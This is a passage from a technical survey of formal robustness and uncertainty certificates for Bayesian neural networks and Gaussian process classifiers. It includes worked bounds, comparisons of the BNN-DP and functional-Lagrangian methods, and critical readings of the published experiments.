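The bound can be loose even when the boxes cover the whole posterior, because the formula uses a separate worst-case input for each box, as with the three networks in the first section's table.

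### Proving that a model stays unsure

If the upper bound for every class is below some threshold $\tau$, the model's confidence stays below $\tau$ at every input in $T$. This guarantee is useful for an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network that classifies digits, because no perturbation within the region can make the model confident in any answer.

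Suppose no network in the boxes gives any class a probability above 0.3, and the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior. The upper bound for each class is then $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37$. With $\tau = 0.4$, this proves that the model is unsure. If the boxes held only 0.8 of the posterior, the bound would be 0.44 and the proof would fail.

Such a proof does not show why the prediction is uncertain. An average of 0.5 may mean that every network gives the class a probability of 0.5, or that half the networks give it a probability of 1 and the rest give another class a probability of 1. Only the second case involves disagreement between networks in the posterior, which bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ can detect. A model that always gives every class the same probability would pass every test of this kind, so the certificates are useful only if the model's predictions are confident on ordinary inputs.

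### Aircraft, digits and traffic signs

In their 2023 study, Wicker and colleagues applied the bounds to three problems. On the HCAS collision-avoidance system, they compared posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and variational inference (VI). The input regions, at 0.125 in each direction, were wider than in their analysis of $P_{\text{safe}}$ but did not cover the whole input space.

| | Mean gap between bounds | Largest gap |
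|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.08 | about 0.16 |
| HMC | 0.11 | 0.72 |

HMC had the higher average lower bound, which Wicker and colleagues take as a sign of greater robustness. But the true value for VI could lie anywhere between its bounds, so HMC is provably more robust in a given region only if its lower bound exceeds VI's upper bound there. HMC also had a few very wide gaps between its bounds, which Wicker and colleagues suggest come from regions with little data, where HMC is more uncertain.

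For MNIST digits, they used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained by a method that promotes robustness. Over 1,000 test images, the mean lower bound for the true class stayed above 0.5 up to a perturbation of 0.075 per pixel, though the bound for many individual images may have been lower. They then tested the network on 1,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, where its confidence without perturbation never exceeded about 0.25. With $\tau = 0.4$, they report that no perturbation of up to 0.06 could force a confident answer, while at 0.10 they could guarantee nothing.

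The largest model was a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that classified two German traffic signs, "construction ahead" and the 50 km/h limit. The colour images have 2,352 input values, each of which could change by up to 2/255. Wicker and colleagues certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified. With $\tau = 0.55$, they also certified that the network's predictions were uncertain for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. Each certificate took 34.2 seconds on average.

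This network classified only 72% of test images correctly, which is poor for a choice between two signs. Ordinary training reached 98%, but Wicker and colleagues then obtained no certificate for any image they tried. The version published in 2024 adds medical images and a new three-class traffic-sign network. That network reached 96% accuracy, but its useful certificates extended only to perturbations of about 0.001, roughly an eighth of 2/255.

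The settings stated in 2023 do not explain these bounds any better than they explain the bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least the share of the posterior outside the boxes, so a gap of 0.08 requires boxes that hold at least 0.92 of the posterior. The five boxes stated for HCAS hold less than a millionth of a VI posterior. Wicker and colleagues state the same setting for the digits and three boxes of 3 standard deviations for the signs. The networks for these two tasks have so many weights that the boxes hold less than $10^{-500}$ of the posterior. The formula would then put the probability of every class between practically 0 and practically 1.

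One possible explanation is that the calculation treated the few sampled boxes as the whole posterior. In that case the published bounds, including the 0.81 for the 50 km/h sign, apply to those boxes and not to the Bayesian model. The HMC results are unaffected if the calculation included every stored network. Gradient attacks on one digit never pushed the average outside the published bounds, but they probably wouldn't have done so either if the average had covered only a mixture of a few boxes.

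### Multipliers that are functions

The bounds above propagate $T$ and a box of weights together through the whole network and average only at the end. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Lagrangian duality to break the problem up by layer. Lagrangian duality is a standard technique for bounding the solution of a constrained problem by replacing a constraint with a penalty for violating it. The size of the penalty is set by a multiplier. Any multiplier gives a valid bound, and one searches for the multiplier that gives the best bound.

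In a network with fixed weights, the constraints require each layer's signal to be the correct function of the previous layer's signal, and one multiplier per neuron is enough. In a Bayesian network, the signals are random, so the constraints require the distribution of each layer's signal to follow from that of the layer before. This must hold at every possible value $z$ of the signal, and each value needs its own multiplier, so the multiplier becomes a function $\lambda_k(z)$.

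Let $z_0$ be the input, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the signals leaving the hidden layers and $z_{K+1}$ the output, and let $h$ be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of a class. For weights that are independent between layers, the bound can be written as

$$\max_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}[h(z_{K+1})] \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K} \max_{z \in Z_k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(z_{k+1}) \mid z_k = z] - \lambda_k(z)\Big),$$

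where $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda_{K+1} = h$, $Z_0 = T$, and $Z_k$ contains every value that $z_k$ can take. The inequality is easy to check. If one averages the bracketed terms over the actual signals instead of maximising them, each $\lambda_k$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the average of $h$ remains. Maximising each term can only make the sum larger.

Consider the small network

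$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x + b),$$

with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The bias $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $w_2$ has mean 2. Try the multiplier $\lambda_1(z) = \theta z$. The first term is $\theta$ times the highest average of $\text{ReLU}(x+b)$, which is 1.083 and occurs at $x = 1$. The second term is the largest value of $2z - \theta z$. With $\theta = 2$, the second term vanishes and the bound is 2.17, which is exact. With $\theta = 1.9$, the second term is $0.1z$. A Gaussian bias has no upper limit, so neither does $z$, and the bound is infinite.

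In this network we can choose $\theta = 2$. In a deeper one, the average of $\lambda_{k+1}$ is a curved function of $z$, and there may be no linear $\lambda_k$ that stays close to it over an infinite range. Berrada and colleagues therefore require a posterior with a finite range, and they cut off each weight's Gaussian at a fixed number of standard deviations. In the example, a cutoff at 3 standard deviations limits $z$ to at most 4, and even the poor choice $\theta = 1.9$ gives a finite bound of about 2.45.

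*Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, the first version of *Make Sure You're Unsure*, proves that the bound becomes tight if the multipliers are flexible enough. Flexible multipliers make the maximisation harder, so in practice users have to trade tightness for speed. *Make Sure You're Unsure* lists another limitation besides the finite range: the guarantees depend heavily on how tightly one can bound the sets $Z_k$ beforehand.

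For a Bayesian network on MNIST, Berrada and colleagues raised the certified robust accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%. They also certified how well uncertainty separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones under attack, raising the guaranteed AUC from 5% to 23%. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is equivalent to guessing. The true AUC may be much higher, but a guarantee of 23% is too weak to justify relying on uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs.

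### What the cut leaves out

Adams and colleagues object that a bound for the truncated posterior is not a bound for the real one. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, they calculate that truncating the posterior at 3 standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of its probability mass.

The objection is much weaker for a wider cut. If the cut keeps a share $c$ of the posterior, and the average probability of the true class over that share is at least $L$, then the full average is at least $cL$, by the same reasoning as for weight boxes. A cut at 5 standard deviations keeps more than 99.8% of the small network's posterior. With 100,000 weights it keeps 94.4%, so a bound of 0.80 would become a sound bound of 0.755. With a million weights it keeps only 56.4%, and most certificates would fail after the correction. The correction is impossible in regression because the outputs are unbounded.

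### Working backwards through the layers

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues from 2023, handles the whole Gaussian posterior. It treats the network as a random system that moves one step at each layer, with the random weights as disturbances. Dynamic programming solves such problems from the end. Let $V_k(z)$ be the average final result given that the signal leaving layer $k$ is $z$. Write $\tilde z$ for $z$ with a 1 added at the end, which multiplies the biases. Then

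$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K \tilde z)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k(\text{ReLU}(W_{k-1}\tilde z))\big],$$

and $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction at $x$. Each step averages over the weights of one layer only.

The bound of Berrada and colleagues is exact when its multipliers $\lambda_k$ equal the functions $V_k$, because the first term is then the exact answer and every other term is zero. Both methods therefore approximate the same functions, which are too complicated to compute exactly in a deep network. BNN-DP replaces them with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

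Suppose a linear function with coefficients $a_i$ and constant $d$ is already known to lie above $V_k$. To go back one layer, BNN-DP needs an upper bound on

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(\zeta_i)] + d,$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the value entering neuron $i$. For a given signal $z$, this value is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is $m_i = \mu_i^\top \tilde z$ and its variance is $s_i = \tilde z^\top \Sigma_i \tilde z$, where $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the weights entering the neuron. The average after the ReLU has an exact formula,

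$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(\zeta_i)] = m_i\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{s_i}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{s_i}{2\pi}}\;e^{-m_i^2/(2s_i)}.$$

Adams and colleagues prove that this average is a convex function of $z$, so any tangent lies below it and, over an interval, the straight line between its endpoints lies above it. In many dimensions, they build the upper function in stages because finding the best plane directly would take too long. If $a_i$ is negative, the upper and lower functions swap.

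In the small network above, the final layer gives $V_1(z) = 2z$, since only the mean of $w_2$ affects the average. The value entering the ReLU has mean $x$ and variance 1. Twice its average after the ReLU is 0.167 at $x = -1$, 0.798 at $x = 0$ and 2.167 at $x = 1$. The tangent at 0 and the line between the ends give

$$0.798 + x \;\le\; V_0(x) \;\le\; 1.167 + x.$$

The averaged output therefore lies between $-0.20$ and $2.17$ on all of $T$. The upper bound is exact, but the tight lower bound is 0.17, which a tangent at $-1$ would have given. If $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, a box of weights that extends three standard deviations from the mean contains networks with outputs of up to $2.3 \times 4 = 9.2$. This worst case is much higher than the true average, even before accounting for the networks outside the box.

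### Splitting the signals instead of the weights

With several hidden layers, $V_k$ is curved and the signal entering it is unbounded, so a single linear bound over the whole range would be very loose. BNN-DP therefore divides the possible signals in each layer into a main box, which holds nearly all the probability, and the region outside it, and uses a different linear bound for each. The outer region's contribution is finite because a Gaussian's tails shrink faster than any linear function grows. If the bounds are still loose, BNN-DP can split the main box further.

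The main advantage of these boxes over weight boxes is that they have one dimension per neuron rather than one per weight. Given the previous signal, a box that extends four standard deviations for each of 256 neurons contains 0.98 of the probability. An MNIST network with 256 neurons has about 200,000 weights, and a weight box of the same relative width contains about 3 millionths of the probability.

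Averaging inside each neuron also lets random deviations cancel. In the previous section's example, a sum of 100 independent weights had an average of 2, but wide weight boxes contained networks with far lower outputs. BNN-DP calculates the average of 2 directly.

For classification, BNN-DP also has to bound the softmax. It divides the possible scores into boxes, takes the lowest and highest class probability in each box, and weights them by the probability that the scores fall in that box. This resembles the weight-box formula, but these boxes have only one dimension per class.

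### How much BNN-DP gains

Adams and colleagues state in their introduction that, compared with the method of Berrada and colleagues, BNN-DP improved the certified lower bound on Fashion-MNIST by 93% on average and was about 1,000 times faster. Their detailed results show smaller gains. For fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, the certified perturbation sizes are on average about 78% larger than with a cut at 5 standard deviations and 62% larger than with a cut at 3. BNN-DP took 22 seconds on average, compared with about 760 for the other method, so it was about 35 times faster.

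The table gives the largest certified perturbation per pixel for some of these networks, averaged over 100 test images, with the posterior truncated at 5 standard deviations.

| Network | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 64 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 64 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
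| Fashion-MNIST, 1 convolutional layer and 1 hidden layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |

The certificates for three hidden layers and for the convolutional networks are too small to cover even a change of one grey level, about 0.004.

The older method certified larger perturbations on all the convolutional networks. Adams and colleagues attribute this to truncation, which removes more of the posterior as networks grow. But truncation can be only part of the reason. The Fashion-MNIST network in the fourth row has roughly 100,000 weights, so a cut at 5 standard deviations would keep around 95% of a fully Gaussian posterior. Moving the cut from 3 to 5 standard deviations also reduced the certified perturbation only from 0.00122 to 0.00112. Another reason is probably that BNN-DP's linear bounds are looser on these networks.

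In regression, the two methods took about the same time, but BNN-DP's bounds were far tighter. For the Kin8nm robot-arm data, with two hidden layers of 128 units and a perturbation of 0.001, BNN-DP bounded the average output within an interval 0.24 wide, compared with about 1,460 for the method with a cut at 5. With three layers of 256 units and half the perturbation, the widths were 69 and 3.4 million, both too wide to be useful. The similar times suggest that BNN-DP's speed in classification comes from its simpler treatment of the softmax, whereas Berrada and colleagues solve a harder optimisation problem.

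### Choosing between the methods

| | Weight boxes | Functional multipliers | BNN-DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Gaussian or stored samples | Finite range, so a Gaussian needs a cut | Gaussian, independent between neurons and layers |
| Average output in regression | Only if the boxes hold the whole posterior | For the truncated posterior | For the whole posterior |
| Main obstacle to scaling | Boxes hold less probability as weights are added | Loose bounds on hidden signals and a hard softmax problem | Bounds loosen with depth, and fine splitting is expensive |

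BNN-DP is the best choice for a small, fully connected network with a Gaussian posterior. Its basic computing time grows only polynomially with the number of layers and neurons. Splitting every neuron's range would take exponential time, but Adams and colleagues needed only two regions per hidden layer in almost all their experiments. With correlations between layers or neurons, the method would have to divide the space of weights again.

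For HMC, weight boxes reduce to checking each stored network, and all the stored networks can always be included. Adams and colleagues suggest a tighter approach, bounding the weighted sum of the networks with linear functions, but did not test it in these experiments. If two equally likely networks output $x$ and $-x$ on $[-1, 1]$, averaging their separate worst cases gives $-1$, while adding the two functions first gives the correct answer, 0.

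Newer tools, such as RAC-BNN and the 2026 smoothing method of Figueiredo and colleagues, avoid these scaling problems by sampling, but neither bounds the original model's average at every input in $T$.

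## Bounding the decisions of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has predictions that are easier to describe than those of a Bayesian neural network, although a Gaussian process has no weights to enclose in boxes. At any single input $x$, the posterior (or its Gaussian approximation) has an explicit mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\Sigma(x)$. In regression and two-class problems, these determine the model's prediction, so bounding both over a region $T$ is enough to certify a decision there.

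*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm for classification, and Patanè and colleagues extended it to regression. Both build on kernel bounds from *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019), which used them to bound the probability that a function drawn from the process changes by more than a given amount.

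### From the kernel to the posterior mean

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, with one term for each training input $x_i$:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_i t_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

In regression, the weights $t_i$ are the entries of $(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$. In classification, they come from the Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Some weights are usually negative, and the sum can have many local minima and maxima, so no general method finds its exact minimum over $T$ quickly.

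The algorithm first replaces each kernel value by something simpler. Take the squared exponential kernel, $k(x, x_i) = e^{-\varphi_i(x)/(2\ell^2)}$, where $\ell$ is a length-scale and $\varphi_i$ is the squared distance to the training input,

$$\varphi_i(x) = \sum_j (x_j - x_{ij})^2.$$

As a function of $\varphi_i$, the kernel is a falling convex curve, so a tangent bounds it from below and a straight line between two of its points bounds it from above, as in BNN-DP. When $T$ is a box, the smallest and largest values of $\varphi_i$ are easy to find one coordinate at a time. Between these values, the tangent and the straight line give

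$$a_i^L + b_i^L \varphi_i(x) \;\le\; k(x, x_i) \;\le\; a_i^U + b_i^U \varphi_i(x).$$

The rational quadratic and Matérn kernels are also convex in squared distance, so the same construction works for them. A periodic kernel needs a different sum over coordinates in place of squared distance.

For a lower bound on the mean, one uses the lower function wherever $t_i$ is positive and the upper function wherever it is negative. Writing $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the chosen coefficients,

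$$\mu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i t_i a_i + \sum_j \sum_i t_i b_i (x_j - x_{ij})^2.$$

For each coordinate $j$, the inner sum is a quadratic function of $x_j$ alone, so one can minimise each coordinate separately and add the results. Each minimum over an interval is at one of the ends or at the turning point, so no numerical search is needed. The computation time grows linearly with the number of training points. Swapping the upper and lower functions and maximising gives the upper bound.

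Suppose there are two training inputs, at 0 and 2, and $\ell = 1$. Let both weights be 1, which happens if both observed outputs are 1.385 and the noise variance is 0.25. The input may be anywhere in $T = [0.5, 1.5]$. Each kernel value lies between 0.325 and 0.882, and adding these intervals would place the mean between 0.65 and 1.76. But when $x$ moves away from one training input it moves towards the other, so the two kernel values can't both be low. The linear functions preserve this connection. With the tangent at the midpoint of the range, the bounds become

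$$1.740 - 0.268\big(x^2 + (x-2)^2\big) \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; 1.904 - 0.279\big(x^2 + (x-2)^2\big).$$

On $T$, the sum of squares lies between 2 and 2.5, so the mean lies between 1.07 and 1.35. The mean's true range is 1.207 to 1.213.

### Bounding the variance

Write $\mathbf{r}(x)$ for the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The posterior variance is

$$\Sigma(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{r}(x)^\top R\, \mathbf{r}(x),$$

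where $R$ is a positive definite matrix that depends on the training data. For the kernels above, $k(x,x)$ is the same everywhere, so only the quadratic term matters.

Blaas and colleagues treat the entries of $\mathbf{r}$ as separate unknowns and use the kernel bounds to derive linear inequalities that restrict the allowed combinations of $\mathbf{r}$ and $x$. Every true pair of $x$ and $\mathbf{r}(x)$ satisfies these inequalities, but so do some impossible pairs, so the resulting bounds may be looser but remain valid.

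The variance is largest when $\mathbf{r}^\top R\,\mathbf{r}$ is smallest. This function is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and standard solvers can minimise it. The problem is a convex quadratic program with one variable for each input coordinate and one for each training point.

Finding the smallest variance requires maximising $\mathbf{r}^\top R\,\mathbf{r}$, a convex function, over a box with one dimension per training point. The maximum lies at a corner of the box, but 1,000 training points give $2^{1000}$ corners, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. A local search can stop at the wrong corner, which would overstate the smallest variance and so would not give a sound bound.

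Blaas and colleagues therefore compute only a lower bound on the minimum. They rotate the variables so that the quadratic form becomes a sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i \hat r_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $R$. They find the smallest and largest possible values of each rotated variable with two linear programs. Over that range, the curve $-\lambda_i \hat r_i^2$ lies above the straight line joining its ends, so they replace the curve with the line. A final linear program minimises the sum of these lines. With 1,000 training points, this takes 2,001 linear programs for each region.

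In the example with two training inputs, the rotated variables are multiples of the sum and the difference of the two kernel values, $k_1$ and $k_2$:

$$\Sigma(x) = 1 - 0.361\,(k_1 + k_2)^2 - 0.449\,(k_1 - k_2)^2.$$

The sum lies between 1.07 and 1.35, as before, and the difference lies between $-0.558$ and $0.558$. Taking both squares at their largest gives a lower bound of 0.21 on the variance, and taking both at their smallest gives an upper bound of 0.59. The variance actually ranges from 0.33 to 0.47.

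### From latent values to class probabilities

A two-class Gaussian process model first produces a latent value, which can be any real number, and then converts it into a probability with a link function. With the probit link, the probability for latent value $f$ is $\Phi(\lambda f)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\lambda$ sets the steepness. Averaging this over a Gaussian latent value has an exact formula:

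$$\pi(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\lambda^{-2} + \Sigma(x)}}\right).$$

A higher mean always raises the probability. The effect of the variance depends on the sign of the mean, because

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Sigma}\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\lambda^{-2}+\Sigma}} = -\frac{\mu}{2\,(\lambda^{-2}+\Sigma)^{3/2}}.$$

More variance moves the predicted probability towards one half, lowering it if the mean is positive and raising it if the mean is negative. The lowest possible probability therefore combines the lowest mean with the highest variance if that mean is positive, and with the lowest variance otherwise. The highest possible probability combines the highest mean with the lowest variance if that mean is positive, and with the highest variance otherwise.

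Suppose the mean lies in $[0.4, 1.0]$, the variance in $[0.2, 0.6]$, and $\lambda = 1$. Then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1.6}}\right) = 0.62 \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1.2}}\right) = 0.82.$$

The probability stays above one half, so the predicted class can't change anywhere in $T$. These bounds may be loose even if the four limits are exact, since the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs.

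The formula also shows that $\pi(x)$ exceeds one half exactly when $\mu(x)$ is positive. Certifying only which of two classes the model predicts therefore doesn't require bounding the variance or solving the linear programs for it. The variance matters for guarantees about confidence, and for decisions where one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, if a diagnosis is required whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds 0.1, the decision can depend on the variance. With a latent mean of $-1.5$, the probability is 0.085 when the variance is 0.2 and 0.118 when it is 0.6, so only the larger variance leads to a diagnosis.

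### Other links, several classes and regression

With the logistic link, the average has no closed formula. Blaas and colleagues cut the line of latent values into intervals $[a_i, b_i]$ and replace the link function $\sigma$ by its lowest value on each, which is $\sigma(a_i)$ because the function never decreases. This gives

$$\pi(x) \;\ge\; \sum_i \sigma(a_i)\, \min_{x' \in T} P\big(a_i \le f(x') \le b_i\big) \qquad \text{for all } x \in T.$$

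Using $\sigma(b_i)$ and the maximum gives the upper bound. The probability of an interval is lowest when the mean is as far as possible from the interval's midpoint and the variance is at one end of its range. It is highest when the mean is as close as possible to the midpoint. If that mean lies inside the interval, the smallest allowed variance maximizes the probability. If it lies outside, the probability rises and then falls as the variance grows. For a mean of 0 and the interval $[1, 2]$, it peaks at a variance of 2.16.

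For two classes, a simpler calculation often gives a much better bound. The logistic function has the same symmetry as the probit, and extra variance again pulls the average towards one half, so the worst combination of mean and variance is the same. The bound is the average at that combination, which can be computed numerically. For the ranges in the probit example, this gives a lower bound of 0.59 on the probability. The sum over intervals gives only about 0.29, however thin the intervals are, because each interval uses its own worst mean and variance. The difference disappears as $T$ shrinks.

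With three or more classes, each class has its own latent value, and the softmax turns these values into probabilities. The same method cuts the latent space into boxes and takes the lowest probability of a class in each, as BNN-DP does. Blaas and colleagues bound the probability that the latent values fall in a box by factoring it into one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, each conditional on the values of the remaining classes. (Their printed formula for the conditional mean has a minus sign where the standard formula has a plus.) The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of classes. With ten intervals per class, three classes require 1,000 boxes and ten classes require ten billion.

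The latent means alone no longer determine the decision in this case. Suppose two classes have latent values fixed at 0.1, and the third has mean 0 and a very large variance. About half the time, the third value is far above the others and its class gets nearly all the probability. The third class's average probability is therefore close to one half, and the other two average about a quarter each, so the predicted class is the one with the lowest latent mean.

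Regression needs only the first part of the method, because the decision is the posterior mean. In the example with two training inputs, the bounds of 1.07 and 1.35 prove that the prediction stays in $[1, 1.5]$ throughout $T$.

### Splitting the region until the bounds meet

All these bounds tighten as $T$ gets smaller, so the algorithm uses branch and bound. To find the lowest class probability over $T$, it keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only $T$, and repeats these steps:

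1. It takes the region with the lowest lower bound.
2. It bounds the mean and variance over that region, and uses them to bound the probability from below.
3. It evaluates the model at a few points in the region. The lowest probability found so far, in any region, is an upper bound on the true minimum.
4. If the gap within the region is still too large, it splits the region in two and puts both halves on the list.

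The algorithm stops when the lowest probability found is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest bound on the list. Blaas and colleagues evaluate the probability at the points that the bounding calculations give for the extremes of the mean and variance, since the probability is likely to be low there.

The bounds are sound at every stage, so a user can stop early. The search certifies a two-class decision once the lower bound on the predicted class's probability exceeds one half. If that probability is below one half at an evaluated point, the point is an adversarial example and the search can also end. The search leaves a case undecided only if the true minimum differs from one half by no more than the tolerance, or if the user runs out of time, whereas the weight-box methods for Bayesian neural networks often leave cases undecided.

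In the regression example, the lowest value of the mean is 1.207. The lower bound computed over the whole of $T$ is 1.071, a gap of 0.137. Bounding the two halves of $T$ separately raises the bound to 1.174 and reduces the gap to 0.033. With four quarters, the gap is 0.008. Each halving cuts the gap by a factor of about four, because a straight line fits a curve much better over a shorter range.

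Blaas and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any tolerance in finitely many steps. The proof requires the mean and variance to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their rates of change are bounded. If the link function rises by at most $\epsilon/2$ on each latent interval, replacing it by its end values introduces an error of at most $\epsilon/2$. In a small enough region, the mean and variance hardly change, so the remaining error is also below $\epsilon/2$. Regions of that size need no further splitting, and finitely many of them cover $T$.

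That finite number can be very large. If the required accuracy means cutting every side of $T$ into four, there are four regions when one input may change, 1,024 when five may change, and about a million when ten may change. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer because it doesn't split regions that clearly can't contain the minimum, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change. Patanè and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

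### Running times on digits

Blaas and colleagues measured the computation required on images of handwritten threes and eights from MNIST, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained on 1,000 images and computed the highest class probability for 50 test images on a laptop, with a tolerance of 0.025. They allowed only a few pixels to change, and chose them with SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive patches in an image.

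When each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average time was under 5 seconds for small numbers of pixels but rose to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. When each pixel could move half as far, ten pixels took a few seconds, because the bounds on a smaller region start out tighter. With five pixels, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 took under 2 seconds on average, even when each pixel could move by 0.25.

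These certificates cover changes to only ten pixels, about 5% of a 196-pixel image, so they don't apply to an attacker who can change more. But each of those pixels can change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That is more than three times the 0.075 that Wicker and colleagues allowed per pixel in their digit experiment with Bayesian neural networks, although every pixel could change there. Because the two sets of certificates cover different attackers, they can't be used to rank the models.

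### Attacks that miss adversarial examples

An exact search can show what a gradient attack misses. Blaas and colleagues compared their results with those of GPFGS, an attack on Gaussian process classifiers that approximates the model as linear near the test point. They examined four points. One came from a synthetic two-dimensional dataset and one from SPAM, a dataset of 4,601 emails, for which they used 11 of the 57 features. The other two were digit images, one with ten changeable pixels and one with three.

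As they gradually enlarged the region around each point, branch and bound eventually found adversarial examples for all four, but the attack succeeded only on the email, where the model was nearly linear. On the synthetic point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so no step size could have worked. On the digits, the attack failed even when the chosen pixels could take any value from black to white, so someone relying on it would have concluded that both images were safe.

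Four hand-picked points can't show how often this happens, and GPFGS is a simple attack. An attack that takes many small steps from several starting points might have found some of the same examples. But the result shows that a gradient search can still fail on a smooth model with few changeable inputs.

Blaas and colleagues also used the bounds to explain predictions. For each input, they compared the range of class probabilities when the input increases with the range when it decreases. In one image of a three, this comparison picked out a patch of pixels on the left, where extra strokes would turn the three into an eight. Whitening the patch lowered the model's probability for "three" from 0.58 to 0.40. On the synthetic dataset, LIME, a widely used explanation method that fits a linear model near the test point, gave the wrong direction of effect for both inputs. Bounds over a small range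 made the same error, but bounds over a large range gave the correct direction.

### The effect of the approximation

The choice of approximate posterior changes the model that the certificate applies to. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) fits its Gaussian to the posterior as a whole and is usually more accurate than Laplace.

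To compare the approximations, Blaas and colleagues computed the difference between the highest and lowest class probability over $T$ for 50 test points from each dataset. A small difference means perturbations have little effect on the prediction. The researchers also measured how far each approximation was from a reference posterior computed by HMC.

| Dataset | Laplace: distance from HMC | EP: distance from HMC | Robustness |
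|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | EP about 5 times as robust |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 | EP more robust, by the smallest margin |
| MNIST, threes and eights | 0.52 | 0.32 | EP about 5 times as robust |

They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the model more robust. The evidence fits this, but it comes from only three datasets, and the gain in robustness was not proportional to the gain in posterior accuracy. EP was seven times closer to the reference on the synthetic data and less than twice as close on the digits, but robustness increased by a similar amount on both.

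The measure also has a weakness, because a model that gave every input a probability of 0.5 would have a difference of zero and count as perfectly robust. A very confident model can also score well, because its probabilities stay near 0 or 1 even when the latent value changes a lot. Some of EP's advantage could therefore come from how confident its predictions are. The kernel is another possible cause, because practitioners tune its length-scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training data. Each approximation estimates this quantity differently, so the two models may have different kernels as well as different posteriors.

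The models became more robust as this tuning increased from 10 to 100 evaluations of the marginal likelihood. Blaas and colleagues contrast this with reports that further training makes ordinary deep networks less robust. They suggest that the extra tuning calibrates the latent mean and variance better to the data.

In the later study, Patanè and colleagues added Fashion-MNIST and again found that robustness increased with the accuracy of the posterior. They also tested three sparse approximations, which replace the training set with a smaller set of inducing points, whose positions the user optimises so that the model fits the data nearly as well. This also reduces the computation needed for certification, since the mean and the variance then depend on kernel values only at the inducing points. With 100 inducing points, computing the lower bound on the variance requires solving 201 linear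 programs per region instead of 2,001. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of changeable inputs.

### Attackers who change a few inputs

Some attackers can alter only a few inputs but can change those as much as they like, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. A box around the test point describes this badly, because the attacker chooses which inputs to change. Full-size MNIST images have 475 pixels that vary noticeably between zeros and ones, so branch and bound would have to search 17.7 million possible choices of three pixels separately.

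*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of inputs an attacker has to change, and the guarantee covers every possible starting point instead of one test image. It considers only confident misclassifications, in which the model goes from being confident of one class to being confident of the other. The model counts as confident when its latent mean is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training points' latent means, so the attacker has to move the mean across the gap between these two thresholds.

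The method takes one input at a time and bounds how much the latent mean can rise when only that input changes. It cuts the input's range into slices and considers every pair of starting and finishing slices. The squared exponential kernel is a product of one factor per input, so for each pair the method can bound how much the changing input could add to a training point's term. This leaves a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions of the other inputs.

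The method bounds the peak of that sum by evaluating it on a grid and allowing for a higher value between grid points. A grid is impractical in many dimensions, so Smith and colleagues first project the training points onto a few directions. Projection never moves points farther apart, and these functions rise as distances fall. With positive weights, the peak of the projected sum is therefore at least as high as the original. The method handles negative weights by combining each with a nearby positive one.

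The calculation gives one number per input, which bounds how far changing that input can move the mean. If the three largest numbers are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 and the gap is 3, changing two inputs can move the mean by at most 2.7, so the attacker must change at least three. The calculation ignores the variance. Smith and colleagues argue that the extra uncertainty only makes the attacker's task harder. This agrees with the probit formula, in which more variance pulls every prediction towards one half.

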